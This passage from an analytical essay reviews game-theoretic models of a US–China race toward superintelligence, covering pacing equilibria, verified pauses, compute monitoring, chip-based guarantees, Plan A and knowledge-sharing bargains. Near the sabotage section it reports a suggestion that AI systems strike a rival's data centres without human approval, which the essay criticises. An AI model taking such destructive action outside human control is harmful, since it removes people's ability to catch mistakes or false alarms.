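Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustration, a country gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from restraint while its rival races. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better once p exceeds one in nine, or about 11 per cent. A country that needs so little confidence in its rival could accept quite imperfect verification, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement.

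A wider gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and a mutual race lowers the confidence required, as they say, but only if the payoff from racing alone stays low. If racing alone yielded 9 instead of 2, the required confidence would be 50 per cent, even with the same payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. If racing alone yielded more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough.

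The argument therefore depends on how badly things would go for a country that raced alone, and this is its weakest point. Much of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe comes from competitive pressure. A country whose rival was holding back would face less of that pressure and could use part of its lead to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and the payoffs are illustrations, not estimates.

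One of their examples shows that danger alone won't stop a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. If it regards a Chinese success as just as disastrous as losing control, it will build. Only greater confidence in Chinese restraint would change that choice.

### Letting the rivals respond

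Neither of these models lets a country slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which they wrote after Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. They ask when two AI companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms cannot change g.

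There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the chance of disaster per unit of time is the hazard rate λ, which may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Because the danger comes from existing capability, a pause removes it only once the threshold has risen to the more capable firm's level.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability Aᵢ and a rival with capability Aⱼ earns profits at the rate e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and a higher r means less patience. (Over one unit of time, the discount factor δ used earlier equals e^(−r).)

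Suppose that the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, which means developing at speed g, they stay there, run no risk and see profits grow at g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, this is worth

P = 1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms move above the threshold and into danger. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger with the effective hazard, λₑ. It is the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value as the actual rate, which may rise during the race. Racing is then worth

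R = 1 / [r − (α − β) + λₑ].

Pacing is at least as good as racing when the bottom of the first fraction is no larger than the bottom of the second. The r terms cancel, which leaves

λₑ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

On the right is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace. On the left is the danger they avoid.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The condition holds because the hazard exceeds the right-hand side, which is 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4, more than racing, which is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

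### Why a better outcome may not be an equilibrium

That comparison shows that both firms would be better off if both paced, but not that either would keep pacing when it could race.

The difference is easiest to see if the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as a firm crosses the threshold and stays there. Suppose each firm had to fix its speed permanently at the start. A firm would get 0.417 if it raced alone, 0.4 if both paced, 0.345 if both raced, and 0.256 if it paced alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, even though the danger is large enough for both to prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing.

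In the actual model, firms see each other's progress and respond. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov-perfect equilibria, in which choices depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. They find three ranges of effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | Range in the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
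| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

In the lowest range, a firm can guarantee itself at least R by racing, whatever its rival does, and R is more than it would get from pacing. The upper boundary is above the lower one because it applies to a firm that slows down alone. That firm gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth. If its rival slowed too, the firm would avoid the (1 − g)β of losses caused by the rival's extra progress. If the rival always races, the firm still bears those losses, so the danger has to be greater before slowing down is worthwhile.

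Pacing can last even if firms don't remember broken promises, because a firm that breaches the agreement gains a lead in capability and the other firm responds to that lead. If firms can respond to past conduct as well, and the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, a trigger strategy can also sustain pacing. When the firms start level at the threshold, this strategy sustains pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

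In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. It can race immediately, or slow to the safe pace and let its rival catch up. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if both firms then keep to the safe pace, but 0.340 if both race once the rival has caught up.

The leader has to accept losing its lead in either case. In this equilibrium the follower races until it has caught up, and the leader waits only if its lead is small. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the largest lead at which it will wait is about 0.29, where it earns 2.4 times as much as the follower. The pacing that Amodei proposed, by contrast, was meant to preserve the American lead.

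Firms may also refuse to pause if they start late. If two level firms are already past the threshold, a pause stops their profits growing while the danger continues. In the same example, they will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 past the threshold. If they are further past it, they race, even though the same hazard would have kept them pacing had they started at the threshold. An agreement that would be self-enforcing if signed today might not be after more racing.

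### Danger, safety research and patience

A higher hazard favours pacing, and so does faster progress on safety. Faster progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also raises the threshold more quickly, so firms can develop quickly without crossing it and gain little extra growth by racing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing would then be the only equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9.

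Faster safety research may not be enough to prevent racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at low levels of danger, even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

Patience (a lower r) helps when the danger grows during the race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, greater danger. If the hazard is constant, r has no effect on the boundaries. Patience matters more in other models, and it barely helped in the finish-line example.

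These firms count only their own lost profits, so a choice that is rational for them may be terrible for everyone else. With a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.4, so both firms prefer to race. Yet that hazard gives a 33 per cent chance of disaster in the time joint racing takes to multiply their profits by 2.7. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that gave some weight to the harm to society would race in fewer cases. If the firms are patient enough, the model also has equilibria in which they take turns at risky development and both do better than under pacing.

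### When a rival's progress stays hidden

AI companies often use models internally that are more capable than the ones they have released. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible and begins to affect profits and risk only after a lag L.

A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can detect the racing. The rival then races too, but both firms are now moving at the same top speed, so it cannot close the gap. The cheating firm keeps its lead and the extra profits until disaster strikes.

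With the constant hazard of 0.9, the gain from cheating rises quickly with the lag. Pacing is worth 0.4 throughout.

| Lag (L) | Value of secretly racing |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

Pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. These units have no calendar meaning, so the limit can't be converted into months.

Below the lower boundary, pacing fails at any lag. At or above the upper boundary, it can survive any lag because the danger alone is reason enough to slow down. Transparency therefore matters most between the boundaries, where a firm paces only because it expects its rival to notice and respond. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so the danger does not guarantee restraint when progress is hidden.

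Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Their example is outside evaluators, such as staff from the research organisation METR, working inside a company. Amodei's plan begins with the same measure. Governments that adopted it would face the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, which is that inspectors who can see a rival's latest models can also learn from them.

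### From firms to countries

The players in this model are firms. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Some features of the model carry over easily from companies to governments. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would lose more in a disaster than a company that lost its future profits, which favours pacing. Governments may also care more than firms do about their relative position. That would bring β close to α, because a rival's progress would do nearly as much harm as one's own progress did good. The lower boundary would then be close to zero, and the upper one would stay where it was. Both countries would prefer joint pacing at almost any level of danger, but over a wide range neither would slow down alone. An agreement would be most useful in that range.

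The comparison is weakest on what happens after a breach. A cheating firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model gains a lasting lead, but its rival stays in business and can always race in response, and neither wins outright. If a secret advance gave a country a decisive advantage, racing in response would come too late, as act65 argues. Roussel and colleagues' model does have a winner, but it gives the other side no chance to respond. A model of the US–China race would need to include both an outright winner and the chance to respond.

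### Whether governments believe in the danger

All these results depend on what governments think would happen if control were lost. A disaster they don't expect won't deter them, however likely it is.

Doubt on one side can be enough to cause a race. If one of the two equal countries whose thresholds were 1.6 and 8.9 puts C at 1, it will race whatever the other does. The other will then race too, unless it thinks that losing control would be almost nine times as bad as a safe win would be good.

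Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger has been rising. They cite researchers' open letters from 2023 and a poll that year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern spread, but most of it predates the second Trump administration, and none of it measures whether a government's estimate of C has passed a threshold.

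Statements from Washington in 2026 mostly treated losing the AI race, rather than a danger shared with other countries, as the main risk. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). In September, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and judge that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would pursue the goals its makers intended.

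Chinese statements about AI sound different from American ones. At the White House summit on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two sides differed in much the same way in Shenzhen in November.

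Neither leader's words are strong evidence of what his government believes. Xi gave up nothing by making his statement, and a country that is behind has reason to favour limits on the country ahead even if it doubts the danger. Beijing had also dismissed Amodei's warnings that month. Trump was speaking partly to an American audience, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public.

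Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. This would not necessarily lead to a race, because a government that dismisses superintelligence has little reason to hurry towards it. The worst case for restraint is a government that believes in the prize but not the danger. Trump's slogan fits that description better than Xi's.

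Some governments might accept the danger and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. This could be rational. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal countries run a 15 per cent risk whenever they put C below 1.6.

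Each government's beliefs about the other also matter. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence. Neither country has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Washington had loosened some chip export controls before tightening them again in November. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. That fear is well founded in an assurance game, because a country that would rather hold back will still race if it expects its rival to.

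## The case for verified agreements that hold for a limited time

The finish-line argument and Fudenberg and Koh's model differ on whether a country that discovers a breach can still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how many months a country would have to respond, and how that number changes during a pause. Gan finds that two rivals could willingly keep a verified pause, but only until growth in computing power (compute) makes a secret advance too quick to deter on terms both would accept.

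Gan offers the model as a way to test proposals such as *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario has the United States and China delay superintelligence by a decade, partly by pausing frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

### How long a country has to respond

Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop improving their AI's capabilities for 36 months while continuing safety research. A follower that secretly breaks the agreement advances through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows (diffusion). Catch-up time is the number of months the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

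Diffusion is fast while there is a lot to copy and slows as the gap closes. Let G be the gap in capability, a the amount of it that the follower's own research closes each month, and k the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If a is constant, catch-up time is

(1/k) ln(1 + kG/a).

Suppose the follower's own research closes one-thirtieth of the original gap each month, and diffusion at first closes four times as much. Together they close a sixth of the gap in the first month, so the follower counts as six months behind. Catching up still takes about 12 months, because diffusion weakens as the follower catches up.

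Gan's full version adds growing compute, with parameters chosen so that catching up initially takes 12 months. That figure is based on forecasters' judgement rather than data.

The response window, w, is catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A leader that learns of the breach and restarts within the window still has a lead. The baseline assumes that restarting takes no time, so w begins at 12 months. Gan assumes, without deriving it, that the follower would also have 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader.

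### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

The countries agree on a monitoring intensity, m, which is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if one country were cheating. Findings come at random, so the chance that inspectors expose a cheat within the window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With m = 0.05 and w = 12, that chance is 45 per cent.

A cheat whom inspectors expose in time ends up in a race and gets R. Otherwise it gets T. Each country pays for monitoring in advance whether or not it then cheats, so the cost has no effect on the decision to cheat. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

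C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

Subtracting R from both sides gives C − R ≥ e^(−mw)(T − R). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)].

The quantity ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

That is the incentive compatibility condition. The participation condition sets an upper limit. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, and a country that refuses the agreement gets R, it will join only if C − ηm ≥ R, which means

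m ≤ (C − R) / η.

Both conditions must hold for both countries. When the countries have the same payoffs, costs and windows, no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions unless w is at least ξη / (C − R), which Gan calls the critical window.

### The baseline example

Gan builds the payoffs from a few assumed values. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Hence

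- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring, both countries would advance. The temptation ξ is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. With η = 27, neither country will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556 findings a month. The critical window is 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

At the start, when the window is 12 months, inspectors can deter cheating with a detection rate of only 0.0319 a month. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to find a breach and would have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the window. That is enough because a country that cheats can expect a payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, which is the same as it gets by complying.

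Deterring a breakout is therefore much easier than preventing one. A government that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed about two times in three. To have a 90 per cent chance of exposing it in time, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each of them 5.2, more than twice what cooperation is worth. Even if they spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, they would have only a 49 per cent chance at the start of exposing a breakout in time.

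### Why an agreement that works at signing can fail later

Capability stands still during the pause, but both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. After two years, a secret programme could do its own research four times as fast as on the first day. Diffusion does not speed up, so catch-up time falls by about half rather than three quarters.

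| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout stays at 32 per cent, but inspectors have less and less time in which to achieve it. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so both would refuse to pay for it. The two payoffs are equal at month 18.9, when catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months.

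Inspectors comparing the two countries' models would see the same gap in month 24 as on the first day. Gan contrasts this with Powell's argument about shifting power, in which the balance itself moves. During the pause, the visible balance stays the same and only the speed of a possible breakout changes. A fixed standard for inspectors can therefore become obsolete. Detecting a breach within ten months protects the leader at the start of the pause, but is too late for a breach that begins in month 12.

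### Making the agreement last longer

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response.

| Change from the baseline | Last month at which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
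| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months. After month 31.8, the 36-month pause would end on schedule before a country that cheated could catch up, so an unanswered breakout is no longer a threat. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the window the countries have even on the first day.

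Safety research extends the agreement by making it worth more. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Gan considers an agreement that commits both countries to the leader's safety research and has inspectors verify it. In simulations of a completed 36-month pause, this lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's assumed 10 per cent risk raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout is then less tempting and both countries will pay more to prevent one, so the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. The agreement lasts longer than in the baseline if verifying the safety research adds less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

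Negotiators could also choose a shorter pause. If the payoffs stayed the same, a 25-month pause would avoid the failure at month 18.9, because the follower could not catch up in the roughly six months that remained.

### Whether the injured country would restart

As in the repeated game, the threat to resume development is credible only if R exceeds S. In the baseline, restarting recovers half of strategic control, and the country has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to benefit from it, so the gain is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs, and the added danger lowers the value of survival by 0.2. The country would restart because the gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8.

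If a race is dangerous enough, a country whose rival breaks the agreement would rather accept the loss than race in response. The baseline game has milder risks than the scenario behind Gan's simulations, where racing from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and completing the pause carries a 2.3 per cent chance. With the risks in Gan's scenario, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting after a breach, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, so something else would have to prevent a breach in the first half-year.

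The shared danger that discouraged racing in Roussel and colleagues' model can therefore also undermine the threat that enforces a pause. If the danger is much milder, with a race carrying a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails after month 0.1, or after month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

### What the dates depend on

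The decimal places result from calculation and don't reflect precise measurements. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and also chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. The dates show how the conditions interact and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

Gan also solves the game for one review date at a time, so countries in the model never renew the agreement, renegotiate it or build up a record of good conduct. Gan expects repeated renewal to make cooperation easier, and false alarms or strategic investment in compute to make it harder. Discounting would also make it harder, because an impatient cheat would care less about being caught late. Gan gives cooperation its full value of 2.5 at every date, which assumes that the pause runs to the end. Governments that expected the pause to collapse in month 19 would presumably value it less when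 they signed.

In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats undetected from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of capability first, in month 39.6. The response window for the follower's breakout therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead to disastrous effect before then. The leader's own breakout could matter more. If the time to respond to that also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. More evenly matched countries also generally have less time.

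Much of the benefit also depends on what follows the pause. A completed 24-month pause lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If both countries finish, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent.

### A simpler test, with guarantees built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion with a simpler model in *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, or block uses that the agreement prohibits.

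In the model, mutual compliance is worth 1 to each country, winning a race is worth U, and losing is worth 0. If one country breaks the agreement, the other abandons it on finding out. The race that follows ends in catastrophe with probability D, leaving both with 0. Let P be the chance that the country that cheated first wins. The agreement is stable if

U(1 − D)P < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and D = 0.1 as reasonable values. The agreement then holds as long as P is below 74 per cent. They expect rapid detection to keep P close to one half, where cheating is worth only about 0.68. The result is sensitive to the prize. With U = 2, the limit on P falls to 56 per cent. If D is more than 1 − 1/U, or 33 per cent when U = 1.5, no chance of winning justifies cheating. (The report gives this threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from the inequality.)

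They use the same test for joining a treaty, and argue that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might accept one. At the values they suggest, the leader would refuse, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and the treaty only 1. It would join if D were more than about 17 per cent, or if the follower made concessions worth more than 0.08. The follower would still gain from a treaty after making concessions of about that size, since it expects 1 from the treaty and only 0.27 from a race.

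P combines how fast a cheater advances, how soon inspectors notice and how quickly the rival responds, which Gan models separately. Aarne and Petrie hold P constant, but if a breakout gets faster as compute accumulates, P will rise during the agreement. They leave out the cost of monitoring, so an agreement could pass their test and still cost more than the countries will pay. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A country that expected to survive defeat would have less to fear from racing.

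Chips that block violations are not necessarily a better basis for an agreement than chips that only report them. A country that found a way around the block could gain a larger advantage, because the block would still hold back its rival. Under a reporting-only agreement, both countries keep large amounts of unrestricted compute and could use it to race very fast if the agreement collapsed.

### Plan A and the problem of accumulating compute

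Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the planners expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capability until AI matched the best human experts, pause there, and use those systems to work on alignment.

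Alexander thinks such a deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because relations between the countries could break down. A project using the untraced 1.5 per cent of chips could also eventually start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, though the planners estimate this would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also make it easier to train dangerous systems on small, scattered machines that inspectors could not find.

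Tom Davidson describes a more immediate danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Under Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 it might take a day. Companies would also have published new algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use, and a cheat could adopt these at once.

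Gan's example is less alarming, partly because a tenfold increase in compute makes the follower's own research only about three times as fast. Compute also grows faster in the example than Plan A expects during the pause. By month 18.9 in Gan's baseline, compute has grown about ninefold, which would take more than three years at any of the rates Forethought cites for 2034 to 2040, and nearly five in the middle of the range. If everything else in the example applied in 2035, the agreement could survive for most of the planned pause. But if Davidson is right about the speed of a breakout, inspectors would have days rather than months to respond.

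He proposes starting instead with a ban on compute growth, while letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, that would stop catch-up time from falling. It would also preserve flexibility, because countries can add chips later more easily than they can agree to destroy them. The proposal has two drawbacks. Software advances leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and Davidson thinks systems made more capable by extra compute are probably safer than those made more capable by new algorithms.

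### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A country could also respond to a breach by damaging the rival's project through cyberattacks, pressure on its suppliers or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. Some strategists think the possibility of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) treats sabotage as a fallback if either country refuses inspection.

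A harsher punishment makes imperfect monitoring more effective. In Gan's baseline, a race leaves an exposed cheat with a payoff of 1.0. If sabotage left it with 0 instead, the temptation ξ would fall to ln(3.2 / 2.5), or about 0.247, and the critical window would fall to 4.4 months. The follower's catch-up time does not fall that low until after month 30.

But the injured country must also prefer sabotage to its other choices, and the cheat may retaliate. Plan A faces this problem because it relies on what its planners call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other would destroy the cheat's data centres.

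Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. A country that did so would lose its own data centres in return, but it would keep them if it raced instead. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from striking first, and here it would keep a country from punishing a breach. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since the reserves of chips outside the scheme would be mostly American. After mutual destruction, China would have about a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from about half.

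The threat is credible only if the injured country would rather lose its data centres than risk a fast intelligence explosion, and a new president might not share that view. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could solve this problem by striking as soon as they detected a violation, without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but nobody would have a chance to notice a mistake before the strike. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real inspectors could raise a false alarm, which under this arrangement could start the conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent.

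### What inspectors could verify by late 2026

By late 2026, engineers had working pilots of some verification tools, but no complete system that two distrustful governments could rely on. Most proposals focus on compute. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that leading models require it and that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to the brief, the compute used to train frontier models had doubled roughly every six months for a decade, the same rate Gan assumes for installed compute.

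Inspectors would need to know where the chips were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspections with on-chip features that would confirm the chips' location remotely. Inspections could begin immediately if countries opened their data centres. Hidden chips are harder to rule out. A Plan A supplement, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The planners remain substantially uncertain about such projects.

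They would also have to check what declared data centres were doing without learning their secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one method that doesn't require the two sides to trust each other's digital equipment. Devices on the data centre's network record its traffic. The operator keeps the records and gives inspectors only signed hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that would expose any later alteration. Inspectors choose a random sample, and the operator enters the original records into a secure environment that repeats the computation and releases an answer in an agreed format.

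The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot of this kind on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes both its failures and its successes. Alexander wrote in July that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

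Imperfect verification could deter a breach. In Gan's baseline, a one-in-three chance of exposing a breakout in time is enough. Imperfect tools might achieve that if the countries had months to respond, but the tools would be much less useful if a breakout took days.

An article in AI Frontiers argues that governments need not wait for new technology, because they could place human inspectors inside each other's AI companies. Inspectors would question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, while audits of chip makers would help reveal hidden projects. This is probably the quickest way to begin, but it raises the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. The article replies that states can already steal most of the secrets inspectors would see. If so, inspections would reveal little new, but that claim is hard to verify, and neither government has offered such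 access.

Gan's monitoring costs include only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might take home. Those secrets could give the follower more to copy, speeding up a later breakout and shortening the window for a response. The chance of exposing a cheat in time depends on the rate of findings, m, multiplied by the response window, w, so inspections that doubled m but halved w would leave that chance unchanged.

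## The case for sharing gains with the country behind, or pressing it to join

Both countries in Gan's baseline have the same payoffs, so terms that suit one suit the other. When one country is behind, a limit that keeps it there gives it more reason to refuse an agreement or leave it later. Some proposals would therefore change that country's payoffs by rewarding compliance or penalizing refusal.

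### Knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up a dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

In the model, each country has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts G units ahead. A country discovers transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that gives it a lasting advantage, when its knowledge reaches some higher level. Neither country knows what that level is. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same probability, θ, of being the breakthrough.

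Each period has four steps:

1. Each country decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A country that does research gains a unit of knowledge with probability ν. With probability φ, it also causes a failure, such as an accident, which costs each country λ.
3. If a discovery turns out to be TAI, the race ends.
4. Otherwise, the country ahead decides how much knowledge, if any, to give the country behind.

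Each unit of knowledge yields α a period. The countries split the yield of units they both hold, while the leader keeps the whole yield of units only it holds. Giving away a unit therefore reduces the leader's yield by α/2 in every later period. The country that discovers TAI gains τ a period from then on, and the other loses κ. Shared knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

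If the countries ignore each other's past conduct, they race. When basic knowledge is valuable enough, both continue until one discovers TAI, no matter how far behind the other falls. When it is less valuable, a country that falls too far behind drops out.

Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older unit, so the gap stays at G. The leader keeps only the final discovery, TAI, for itself. If the leader withholds a unit or the follower does any research, both race from then on.

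Let D be what the bargain is worth to a country, and let F(g) and L(g) be what a race is worth to the follower and the leader when the gap is g. The follower complies if

D(follower) ≥ F(G).

The leader is most tempted just after a discovery. It shares if

D(leader) ≥ L(G + 1) + α / [2(1 − δ)].

If it withholds, the race begins with a gap one unit wider. The last term is the extra income from being the only country to hold that unit.

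### Why the gap may have to be neither small nor large

Stafford and Trager give an example with δ = 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. When one country does research for a period, each country bears an expected failure cost of 0.25. These numbers imply the following payoffs, which leave out income from knowledge that a country would have either way.

| Gap (G) | Follower complies | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
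|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 33.9 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 37.2 | 36.3 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 37.2 | 37.7 |

The bargain works only when the gap is 2. At a gap of 1, the follower has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race. At a gap of 3, the follower would accept, but the leader has so little fear of losing that it would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

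A follower that complies is certain to lose the contest for TAI, so its payoff is negative. At a gap of 2, it complies only because it would do worse in a race, where it would have to pay for research and would probably lose anyway.

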